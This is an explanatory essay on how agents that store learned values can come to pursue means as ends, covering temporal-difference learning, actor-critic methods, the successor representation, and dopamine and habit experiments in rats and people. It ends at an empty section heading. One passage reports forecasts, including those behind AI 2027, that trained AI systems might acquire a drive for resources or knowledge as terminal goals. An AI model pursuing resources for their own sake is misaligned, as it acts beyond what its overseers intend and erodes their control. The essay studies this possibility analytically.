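# How storing the value of means can turn them into ends

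## Means, ends and stored values

Terminalization is the process in which an agent starts out pursuing something as a means and comes to pursue it as an end. The miser is the old example. He began to save money for what it would buy, and now he saves it and buys nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called this process a "subgoal stomp", and the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Subgoal stomp* gives "goal displacement" as the more standard term.

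One explanation of how means could turn into ends is that agents have limited computation. An agent with a few ultimate aims in a complicated world cannot work out every decision from those aims. So it stores the results of earlier learning and thinking, including estimates of which situations are good to be in, and acts on those. If a situation was good only because of what it led to, the agent may keep seeking it even after it no longer leads to that result. This explanation could apply to any agent that learns and has limited time to think, including rats, people, game-playing programs and language models.

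### Terminal and instrumental values

An agent's terminal values are the things it pursues for their own sake. Its instrumental values are the things it pursues because they lead to something else it wants. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away. They have to drive there, and they need their keys to open the car door and get in, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. They no longer have a reason to drive there or carry the keys, because these were only ways to get the chocolate. They still want chocolate, so they take the keys back out of their pocket and order a chocolate pizza.

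Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with a small model of decision. It has a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a table of how probable each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action).

Suppose a person's sister has pneumonia, and the person assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utilities of the outcomes are the terminal values. The expected utility of giving penicillin also depends on a belief about what penicillin does. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though their utility function had not changed.

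This model has no instrumental values because every action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once the agent has to reason through intermediate events. If state B tends to lead to C however B comes about, a planner who wants C can first find a suitable B and then look for a way to reach it. B then has instrumental value, which Yudkowsky considers only a planning shortcut. The shortcut sometimes fails. For example, a driver who needs to be inside the car would not rip off the door with a steam shovel to get in. In such cases, he writes, the planner has to "toss away the cached value" and compute the expected utility directly. A planner who always did so when it mattered would never come to treat a means as an end by storing its value.

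Philosophers often speak instead of intrinsic value, the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2004). In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) warns against confusing whether a thing is good in itself with whether someone treats it as an end. Terminalization concerns only whether someone treats a thing as an end, as the miser does with money, whether or not money is good in itself.

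### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical signal, has the most precise vocabulary for these ideas. The reward is the number the agent receives at a given step, and it defines what training favours. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps a situation to an action. A state can have a high value but no reward. The supermarket door yields no chocolate, so its reward is zero, but its value is high while there is chocolate on the shelves.

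John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a small game in which the player holds a whole number between 0 and 99. On each of ten turns, the player picks one of four operations: double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. A move that would leave the range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, which are set by a table. Each number along the way still has a value, which is the best final score the player can reach from it. For example, if the score equals the final number, then 97 with one turn left has a value of 99, because the player can add 2.

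One way to find the best move is planning, or model-based choice, which uses a model of the world to work out the consequences of actions. Here the player would try every sequence of moves, and four choices on each of ten turns make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences from a single starting number. The player can instead work backwards once from the last turn and write down the value of every number at every turn. Each entry is the highest of the four entries reachable on the next turn, so a hundred numbers and ten turns need only a thousand entries. On each turn, the player then looks up the values of at most four numbers and moves to the one with the highest value. This player looks only one turn ahead but scores as well as one who tries every sequence.

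Suppose someone swaps the table of points after the player has filled in the entries. The entries are now stale values, meaning that they were right when the player stored them but are wrong now. Wentworth shows that the rule linking each entry to the next four is the same whatever the final scores are, so the old entries still agree with one another. The player can discover the mistake only by comparing them with the new scores at the last turn, and until then heads confidently for numbers that may now be worthless.

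Psychologists draw a similar contrast in animals. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares two ways a rat could represent a simple task, in which it presses a lever to drop a food pellet into a tray, then goes to the tray and eats. A planning rat would know that pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, that going to the tray then leads to eating, and that eating is worth 1. A rat that chooses from stored values would have only a number for each action in each situation: 1 for pressing the lever at the start, 0 for visiting the tray at the start, and 1 for visiting it once the pellet has dropped. The lever's value contains no information about food. Such values are "divorced from the outcomes themselves", and they do not change at once when the outcome loses its appeal.

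The second kind of choice is model-free. The agent picks whatever its stored values or stored policy favour, without working out consequences. It usually acquires the values by temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of a state from the reward just received plus the stored value of the next state. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* why the agent cannot simply correct a stored value when it hears of a change. A stored value is a single sum of expected future rewards. To subtract the part that no longer applies, the agent would need to know how the sum breaks down, but the algorithm never stored the value's provenance, the record of which reward, reached by which route, gave the state its value.

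### Caching and amortization

In computing, a cache stores answers that a program has already worked out. If the same question comes up again, the program returns the stored answer. This doesn't help with a slightly different question, and most questions in life differ slightly from earlier ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give the example of someone looking at a picture. Their eyes and head keep moving, so the brain never gets quite the same image twice. Gershman and Goodman call reusing earlier work across related questions "amortized inference". They count caching as one simple form of it, in which a stored answer becomes part of a new one.

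They also tested whether people do this. The 146 participants in their first experiment saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if not. Participants were told how some officers had behaved and judged whether another had defected. The answer to one of the simpler questions was part of the answer to a harder one. Half the participants got the simpler question first, and their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no such relation among those who got it afterwards. A second experiment found that people also answered the harder question faster when the simpler one had come first. The correlation is modest, and people reused a probability, not a value. But this pattern would be expected if people carry an earlier misjudgement into later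 conclusions without checking it again.

Most AI systems store far more than separate answers. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A direct optimizer works out the best response on the spot. The standard example is a chess program that searches the tree of possible moves before each turn, which needs only the rules and a lot of computing time. An amortized optimizer learns beforehand, from many problems and their solutions, a function that maps problems to solutions. Gathering the solutions and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little. The method is called amortized because the initial work is spread over all the later uses. Planning is a form of direct optimization, and model-free learning is a form of amortized optimization.

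A planner, or direct optimizer, chooses by evaluating the reward of possible futures. Millidge points out that an amortized agent uses reward only for updates during training. Afterwards it repeats and extends the behaviour that earned reward before. With unlimited computation, a planner finds the best solution to its current problem, while an amortized agent finds the best summary of the solutions in its data. A better summary does not help if the world has changed since those solutions applied.

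"Amortized" is often a better word than "cached" for what a trained network has learned, because "cached" suggests a list of facts that the agent knows and could look up. A trained network has no such list. It retains the earlier computation as a way of responding, which is closer to something the agent does than to a record it consults, and which has no single entry that anyone could find and delete. The term "stored value" covers both a table entry and a trained network's output, as long as the agent uses the estimate without recomputing it.

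Few capable agents are purely one kind. Millidge notes that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches through possible moves but uses learned estimates to choose where to look and to judge positions without playing them out. People also mix the two. They rely mostly on amortized responses when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and they plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

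### The claim in five steps

Put together, these pieces give an account of how a means could turn into an end:

1. Working out from its ends how valuable each situation is costs an agent a great deal of computation.
2. So the agent stores the values it has learned or worked out.
3. It later acts on the stored values without the reasons behind them.
4. When the reasons lapse, the stored values persist.
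5. The agent therefore goes on pursuing the former means, as it would pursue an end.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The first is the least controversial as a generalization. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021) open their review, *Memory as a Computational Resource*, by observing that most everyday computations are very demanding. But the first step is false of the trip for chocolate, because a chain of five links takes no effort to recompute. This is partly why the earthquake causes the shopper no trouble. Yudkowsky uses such cases to argue that means do not need to become ends. People get into their cars without valuing open doors as an end, and they do not spend all day opening car doors. He adds that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves.

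That is a fair objection to a careless version of the claim, but the shopper made the plan that day and still has all of it in mind. Drummond and Niv describe a driver who has recently moved house and, while talking to a friend on the way home from work, takes the turn for the old address. The turn isn't part of any plan, and the driver takes it out of a tendency left over from the years when it was the right one. The five steps, if they describe anything real, apply to the driver rather than the shopper.

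An agent that lacks the resources to plan could also remember particular episodes, rather than store values, and repeat the ones that went well. Drummond and Niv think the brain probably uses this method too, especially when experience is scarce. A remembered episode includes its outcome, so the agent keeps the reason for the action, and the third step does not follow from the second. Even an agent that stores only values may be able to reconstruct some of the reasons. Yudkowsky doubts that people keep the whole history of how their values arose. He thinks they can often recover part of it by asking whether they would still do X if Y were the case, though he calls this exercise error-prone.

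How long a stored value outlasts the reason for it depends on how soon the agent experiences the consequences. Model-free values fall when outcomes are worse than expected, so the driver who keeps pulling up outside the old house will eventually lose the habit. If the agent seldom experiences the bad outcomes, the value could last much longer.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, which is also the hardest to establish. The driver does not want to be at the old address and turns round on noticing the mistake. For a few minutes the behaviour looked like the pursuit of an end, but it was only a habit. People disagree about whether any stored value counts as a terminal value, partly because they disagree about what "terminal" means.

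Some forecasts about AI go straight to this last step. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers a future system trained on a wide range of tasks. Learning things and accumulating resources help with nearly all of them, so the system might develop a drive for knowledge or resources as such. But he notes that such goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies for reward that training might instil. He and two colleagues gave estimates of 50%, 80% and 50% for the chance that proxies or goals of this kind would feature prominently in the system's behaviour. For their scenario *AI 2027*, they chose a narrower outcome within this broad category, in which AIs adopt generally useful means as terminal goals. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the three, recalled giving that outcome maybe 10% or 20%. All of these numbers are guesses. Kokotajlo's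 route also differs slightly from the five steps, since training could reinforce a drive for resources simply because it goes along with reward, even in a system that never pursued resources as a means to anything.

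## How temporal-difference learning gives value to intermediate states

The second of the five steps, in which the agent stores what it has learned, is easiest to follow in temporal-difference (TD) learning, because the learning rule fits on one line. Sutton and Barto (2018) devote a chapter of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, to TD learning and call it the idea most central and novel to the field.

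### The update rule

Suppose an agent behaves according to some policy π. The true value of a state s under that policy, written v_π(s), obeys the Bellman equation:

v_π(s) = E_π[r + γ v_π(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward the agent receives on the way there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. E_π means the average over everything that might happen next if the agent follows π. The equation splits the sum of future rewards into the first reward and a single number for the rest.

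The agent does not know the true values, so it keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and corrects it after every step. The simplest version of the rule is TD(0):

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old estimate. The bracket contains the TD error, which is the gap between what the agent expected at s and what it expects one step later, after seeing r and s′. The step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update. V(s′) is itself an estimate, so the agent is using one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping.

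An agent walks down a corridor from a start to a key, and then from the key to a chest. Reaching the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with every value beginning at zero.

In the first episode, the agent reaches the key and receives no reward. The key's value is still 0, so the start's value stays at 0. The agent then opens the chest, and the key's value moves halfway from 0 to 10, reaching 5. In the second episode, the step from start to key still gives no reward, but the key now has a value of 5. The start's target is therefore 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its value moves halfway there, to 2.25. The key's value then rises to 7.5. In the third episode, the start's target is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so its value rises from 2.25 to 4.5, and the key's value rises to 8.75. Over more episodes, the key's value approaches 10 and the start's approaches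 9.

This process doesn't involve working out that the key opens the chest. The rule has no foresight, so it can raise the key's value only after the agent has gone from the key to something good, even if the key would be useful for some difficult plan. If there were a useless lamp on the floor between the key and the chest, the lamp's position would end up worth 10 and the key 9. These values are correct predictions of reward, since standing by the lamp does predict reaching the chest. But a high value is therefore no evidence that a state helps to bring the reward about.

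### Where the reasons go

The finished table contains two numbers, 10 for the key and 9 for the start, but no record of the chest. The key's value would also be 10 if the chest gave a reward of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, or if the key led to a room that gave a reward of 1 on every step forever, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Even this small table illustrates Drummond and Niv's point that a stored value is a sum without its parts.

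The start is a step further from the reward, so the agent learned its value only from the key's stored value, which it had learned from the chest. If a programmer had set the key's stored value to 7.5 before the third episode, the start's value would still have moved to 4.5. The update for the start never uses the chest's reward, so emptying the chest would not change that update until the key's stored value had changed.

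Comparison with Monte Carlo learning helps show whether this effect comes from bootstrapping or would occur with any stored value. A Monte Carlo agent waits until the episode is over, adds up the discounted rewards it received after each state, and moves each estimate towards that total. In the corridor, the total from the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so after one episode the estimated value of the start is already 4.5.

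The two methods are more closely related than they look. If the values stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error for a state equals the TD error there, plus γ times the next TD error, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. In the first episode the TD errors are 0 at the start and 10 at the key, and 0 + 0.9 × 10 gives the Monte Carlo error of 9. TD(0) uses only the first term. A family of methods called TD(λ) uses all of them but shrinks each later term by a further factor of λ per step, so that λ = 0 gives TD(0) and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. The methods agree about the key, which is next to the reward, and differ only in how fast they raise the start:

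| After episode | Key, all methods | Start, TD(0) | Start, TD(λ) with λ = 0.5 | Start, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 6.19 | 7.88 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The Monte Carlo agent did use the chest's reward to set the start's value. But like the TD agent, it stores only the number 9, with no record of where that value came from. This information is lost whenever an agent stores a value as a single number, however it learned the value.

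Bootstrapping lets value spread from one estimate to another with no reward in between. Suppose that after the third episode someone opens a side door into the corridor, beside the key. The agent comes in through the door, reaches the key, and has to stop there. TD(0) gives the doorway a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 8.75, or about 3.9, although the agent has never gone from that door to the chest. A Monte Carlo agent would have to continue to the chest before it could credit the door. An error in the key's value would spread in the same way to the door, and then to whatever leads to the door.

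Usually this is an advantage. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who moves to a new office building but still joins the motorway at the same place. A TD learner can use its old estimates for the motorway on the first day, while a Monte Carlo learner has to build up estimates for the new car park from complete journeys. TD learners can also learn mid-journey. In another example, a driver leaves the motorway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, but 10 minutes later is stuck behind a truck and expects to need 10 more. A TD learner can immediately correct the motorway estimate by the extra 5 minutes. A Monte Carlo learner would have to wait until the driver got home, 23 minutes after leaving the motorway, and would then use the whole error of 8 minutes.

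### From values to a policy

An agent can choose by comparing the values of the places it could go next. Many systems instead train a separate policy, using an arrangement called actor-critic. The critic learns values by the TD rule. The actor is the policy, and it becomes more likely to repeat an action that a positive TD error followed, and less likely to repeat one that a negative error followed. In symbols,

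θ ← θ + β δ ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, β is the actor's step size, δ is the TD error, and the last term is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s.

Suppose the start of the corridor has a second exit, leading to an empty room, and the actor initially chooses each exit half the time. Suppose also that it happens to choose the key in the first two episodes. In the first, the TD error on that step is 0, so the actor does not change. In the second, the error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. If the actor keeps one score for each exit, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax and has β = 0.1, the chance of heading for the key rises from 50% to about 61%. The agent received no reward on that step, so this increase came entirely from the key's stored value.

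This removes more of the information about why the key was worth getting. The critic's value of 9 indicated how much reward to expect, but a trained actor that picks the key 99 times in 100 does not retain even that, because enough training could produce the same 99% whether the key was worth 10 points or a tenth of a point. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, the TD errors average zero and the actor stops changing, but it still tends to go for the key. Engineers can then discard the critic and run the actor alone. A large network might still represent the chest, since it may need to recognise chests for other purposes, but nothing in the update rule requires it to connect the chest with its choice of exit.

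In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare the critic's values to what psychologists call secondary rewards, such as a light that an animal will work for because it reliably comes before food. They argue against confusing these with things an animal finds rewarding from the outset, such as exploring. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to other rewards. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without any further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward stops being rewarding unless the primary reward often follows it. By that test, the key in the corridor is still a means, at least while the critic goes on learning. The test is less useful for an actor running alone with its training switched off, because a missing reward can then no longer change its behaviour.

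### Keeping part of the record

A designer who wants the agent to keep some record of where value came from can give it several values for each state instead of one. Suppose the chest's 10 consists of 6 points of food and 4 of water. The agent keeps a food value and a water value for every state and updates each by the same TD rule, using only that kind of reward. After the second episode, the key's values are 4.5 for food and 3 for water, and the start's are 1.35 and 0.9. These add up to the old 7.5 and 2.25, and the sums will match after every update because the rule only adds and multiplies by constants. The agent predicts total reward as well as before and can also tell how much of the key's value is due to water.

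Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) warn in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that an agent with only a single number to learn from might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. An agent with separate values for food and water could give water more weight when its needs changed and act on the new total immediately.

The separate values identify the kind of reward but not the route to it, so the agent still could not tell that the water was in the chest. The successor representation preserves more of the route by storing how often the agent can expect to visit each later state and keeping the rewards in a separate list. The separate values also describe what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did during learning, so a thirsty agent's old water values would leave out any benefit it could get by behaving quite differently. The designer also has to choose the categories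 beforehand. If food from the chest and food from the garden both count as "food", the agent cannot later separate them.

### Evidence from dopamine

Animals may learn by something like the TD rule. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release. Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

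TD errors in the corridor behave the same way. The error at the chest is 10 in the first episode, then 5, then 2.5, as the key comes to predict the reward. If someone puts the agent at the start without warning, the positive error there grows along with the start's value. Schultz and colleagues simulated a task with two cues, 10 and 20 steps into a trial, and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the model's error signal shifted from the reward to the first cue. They also suggested that dopamine could teach actions as well as predictions. In this actor-critic idea, an animal learns to repeat whatever tends to raise its dopamine. A later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reports that in a task with several steps, dopamine neurons' responses closely followed the size of the TD error at each point.

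The dopamine signal, like a single number, seems to carry little information about the kind of reward. The monkeys' neurons responded in much the same way to apple and to juice. But the brain keeps some track of which reward is which. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between them. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just had plenty of, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were next tested hungry. A single stored total could not have changed so selectively.

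The most direct challenge to the TD account concerns whether value moves backwards one step at a time. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when something good happens, the animal searches its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would predict. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning. They ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions, and report that the results favoured theirs every time. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at unpredictable moments. If dopamine signalled a prediction error, the response should have been largest for the first drops and shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place, but it grew in every animal.

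Three of the tests resemble the corridor example. In two of them, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, much as the start leads to the key and then the chest. Under TD(0), the dopamine response to the second cue should rise before the response to the first, like the columns for the key and the start. Jeong and colleagues found that both responses rose together and diverged only later. They then suppressed dopamine neurons between the second cue and the reward, which under TD should have prevented learning about the first cue, but all the mice still learned. In the third test, which used a single cue, they did not see the response move gradually backwards through the delay between the cue and its reward, although another group reported such a shift the same year.

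The simultaneous rise does not rule out TD learning in general, because with λ = 0.5 the start gains value in the first episode, alongside the key. The suppression result is harder to reconcile with TD learning, because artificially low dopamine during the delay should have lowered the first cue's value under any λ above zero as well.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with an experiment whose results the rival theory cannot explain. Mice learned that an odour led to water three times in four. Some then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. The unannounced water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the first odour. When the extra water had its own odour, licking did not fall and the dopamine response fell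 much less. A retrospective measure of how often the first odour had preceded water is the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

TD learning can explain this result if the model also assigns values to the waiting time between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour brings less of an improvement. But the prediction depends on how the modeller divides up the waiting time. A version that ignored it predicted no change in either group, and one that timed it perfectly predicted a fall in both. Jeong and colleagues had already objected that this freedom makes the TD account impossible to refute. Qian and colleagues reply that neural networks trained with the TD rule developed representations similar to the best hand-made one without being given it. That is a good answer about the extra water, but it does not explain the experiments with two cues.

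The dispute has continued. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice trained with ten minutes between trials learned a cue in about 9 trials, while mice trained with one minute between trials took about 94, so both groups needed roughly the same total time. The TD rule does not predict this, since α is a number the modeller sets. In support of TD learning, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when researchers artificially activated one type of neuron in untrained mice, dopamine neurons responded with something like the TD error of the imposed pattern. Naoshige Uchida, whose group did that work, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that it does not show that all reward learning depends on TD learning. Vijay Namboodiri,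 who proposed the rival theory, said it does not completely rule his out. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), including Uchida, had already conceded in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that the original prediction-error account was probably too simple.

The theories disagree about what an animal retains, which matters for how means become ends. A TD learner stores a number for each cue, while a retrospective learner stores a link between a particular reward and the cue that came before it, and so keeps a kind of record of where the cue's value comes from. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* also provides evidence for links. In its three experiments with rats, artificial bursts of dopamine helped the animals associate the preceding cues with whatever came next, but did not make the cues valuable in themselves.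 This evidence doesn't affect artificial agents programmed to use the TD rule, but it makes the corridor a less certain model of how rats learn, and presumably of how misers do.

Rats may well use both temporal-difference learning and an internal map to value the places on the way to a reward. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) recorded dopamine as rats ran freely through a maze in which the rewards kept changing. Dopamine rose as a rat approached a reward port, in proportion to the value of each place along the way. Some changes in value spread back gradually along the paths the rat had taken, as they do in temporal-difference learning. Others occurred throughout the maze, including in places the rat had not just visited, which suggests that it was working out those values from an internal map.

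## What happens to stored values when the world or the reward changes

Suppose the agent in the corridor has finished learning, with stored values of 10 for the key and 9 for the start, and someone then empties the chest.

On its next trip, the agent walks from the start to the key. It gets no reward on the way, as usual, and the key's stored value is still 10, so the start's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and its value stays at 9. The agent then opens the chest and finds nothing, so the key's value moves halfway from 10 to 0, reaching 5. On the second trip, the start's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Its value falls from 9 to 6.75, and the key's falls to 2.5.

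| Trips to the empty chest | Key | Start, TD(0) | Start, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.81 | 0.56 |

A planner stops as soon as it knows the chest is empty, but the TD learner cannot use that information. It has to experience the loss, and even then it adjusts slowly, for two reasons. First, each update closes only half the gap between the stored value and the new estimate, which is sensible if the chest is only occasionally empty. Second, the correction spreads back only one place per trip, so a place ten steps before the key would keep its full value for ten trips.

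The agent loses reward during this delay if it could be doing better elsewhere. Suppose the start's other exit leads to a coin worth 3. The agent compares 3 with 0.9 times the key's value, which is 9 before the first trip, 4.5 before the second and 2.25 before the third, so it makes two useless trips before switching to the coin. If someone now refills the chest, an agent that always takes the exit with the higher estimated value will never find out, and the key's value will stay at 2.5. Stale values that are too low can therefore last indefinitely, while those that are too high tend to be corrected because the agent acts on them and gets less reward than it expected.

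Suppose someone carries the agent straight to the key ten times and lets it open the empty chest each time. The key's value falls to about 0.01, but the start's value is still 9, because the rule changes it only when the agent steps out of the start. If the agent has to choose between this corridor and another, it will still rate this one at 9. Researchers have used versions of this test on rats, people and artificial agents. They change what happens at the end of a route, let the subjects learn about the end alone, and then see how they behave at the beginning.

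### Rewards, routes and needs

Emptying the chest changes a reward. The routes between places can change too, for example if someone fits a new lock and the key now opens a different chest with only 1 point in it. Or the agent's needs can change while the world stays the same. If the chest contains water and the agent has just drunk its fill, the key still leads to the water, but the agent doesn't need any. Formally, this is also a change of reward, because the reward is the number the agent receives for drinking. But it affects every source of water at once, and the agent could notice it without going anywhere.

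An agent with one stored number per place is equally slow to respond to all of these changes. An agent that plans with a list of rewards and a map of routes only has to correct the entry that is now wrong. The successor representation, mentioned earlier, comes between the two. It keeps expected visits and rewards apart, and the agent works out a value only when it needs one:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

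R(s′) is the reward at place s′. M(s, s′) is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to s′ after starting from s, with each visit shrunk by a factor of γ for every step of delay. *Reward Bases* derives the formula in two lines. If r is the list of rewards and T is the table of probabilities of moving from one place to another, then the values are

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

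where I is the table that leaves the agent where it is. The rewards come out of the bracket as a common factor, so the agent can store the bracket once and multiply it by whatever the rewards happen to be today.

In the corridor, the agent receives a reward when it arrives at a place, so counting visits from the next place is simplest. From the start, the agent expects 1 visit to the key and 0.9 to the chest. From the key, it expects 1 visit to the chest. The start's value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before. When the agent learns that the chest is empty, it changes one entry in the reward list from 10 to 0, and the values of the key and the start both become 0 the next time it calculates them.

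The agent has a harder time adjusting to the new lock. If it learns M by the TD rule with the same step size, its expected visits to the old chest from the key fall from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25, while those from the start stay at 0.9 and then fall to 0.675. These are the numbers from the emptied chest divided by ten. The agent has stored the route as a single sum over many steps, so it adjusts to a changed route as slowly as an ordinary TD learner adjusts to a changed reward.

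Two experiments tested whether people show this asymmetry. In the first, 58 people saw two chains of three pictures, each leading to a different reward, and learned which chain was better. They then saw only the later parts of the chains. In some games the researchers had swapped the two rewards, and in others the links, so that the middle picture of each chain now led to the end of the other. Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. A planner should adjust equally well to both swaps. A learner with only stored values should keep its old preference after either one, because nobody saw the starting pictures again until the final question. People changed their preferences after both swaps, but more after a swap of rewards. They also took longer to answer after a swap of links.

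The second experiment, in which 88 people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, also tested whether people are just worse at learning about links than about rewards. In one condition, the researchers put a large new reward behind a door that people had previously had no reason to choose. The links stayed the same, so people had only to learn about the reward. But someone relying on stored visit counts would not expect to go through that door, so the new reward would not raise the value of the first room on the way to it. People did about as badly in this condition as when the links changed. A mixture of planning and the successor representation fitted the results of both experiments, but neither did alone. This is good evidence that people store something about routes, though it is less clear how they acquire it. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note in *Trial-by-trial learning of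 successor representations in human behavior* that researchers have often assumed that people learn it by TD bootstrapping but have seldom tested this.

### Rats that keep pressing

Psychologists had been running a simpler version of the test on rats since the early 1980s. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food, so the rats could not learn from new results of pressing. The rats that now disliked the lever's food pressed less than the others. Disliking the food could not by itself have lowered a stored value for pressing, so these rats must have retained some connection between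 the lever and its particular food.

Later experiments by Dickinson's group gave rats much more practice, which psychologists call overtraining. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how the overtrained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. This fits the account of stored values well, because the rats first had a reason to press and, after enough practice, pressed without it. But overtraining doesn't always have this effect. Rats that could choose between two responses during training remained sensitive to the value of the food even after a great deal of practice.

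In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Apparently they had to learn by eating how good a pellet was in that state. If so, a rat could plan well and still press too much because the value it had stored for the pellet itself was out of date. With more of these meals, even overtrained rats pressed detectably less, so at least some of their pressing still depended on what they had learned about the food.

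### Habits in people

Although everyone has habits, psychologists find them hard to produce in the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016. In one, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some had 2 practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Extra practice did not make the students press more often.

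Two of the attempts repeated the only earlier experiment that had found an effect of overtraining in people. Participants pressed keys to earn snacks, either for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. In the second repeat, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100 times. Both groups then pressed less for the unwanted snack, and the drop relative to the other snack was about the same in each group.

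De Wit and colleagues interpret this cautiously. People in all five experiments kept pressing somewhat for things they no longer wanted, which could be a sign of habit, but more practice did not increase it. Three days of practice may have been too short, since a diary study they cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Or the participants may have formed habits and overridden them, which is easy to do in a quiet room with one simple task.

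Later experiments had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people through a mobile phone game instead of in the laboratory, and found that longer training made them less sensitive to a loss of value. But the most engaged players, who had practised and won more, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants from one experiment and 30% from another. Overtraining can probably produce habits in people, but the effect is fragile, and the amount of repetition predicts its strength poorly.

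Even a clear habit would not prove that someone had stored a value. The person could be like an actor without a critic in the corridor example, pressing a key because the picture on the screen triggers the movement, with no estimate of how good pressing is.

### The two-step task

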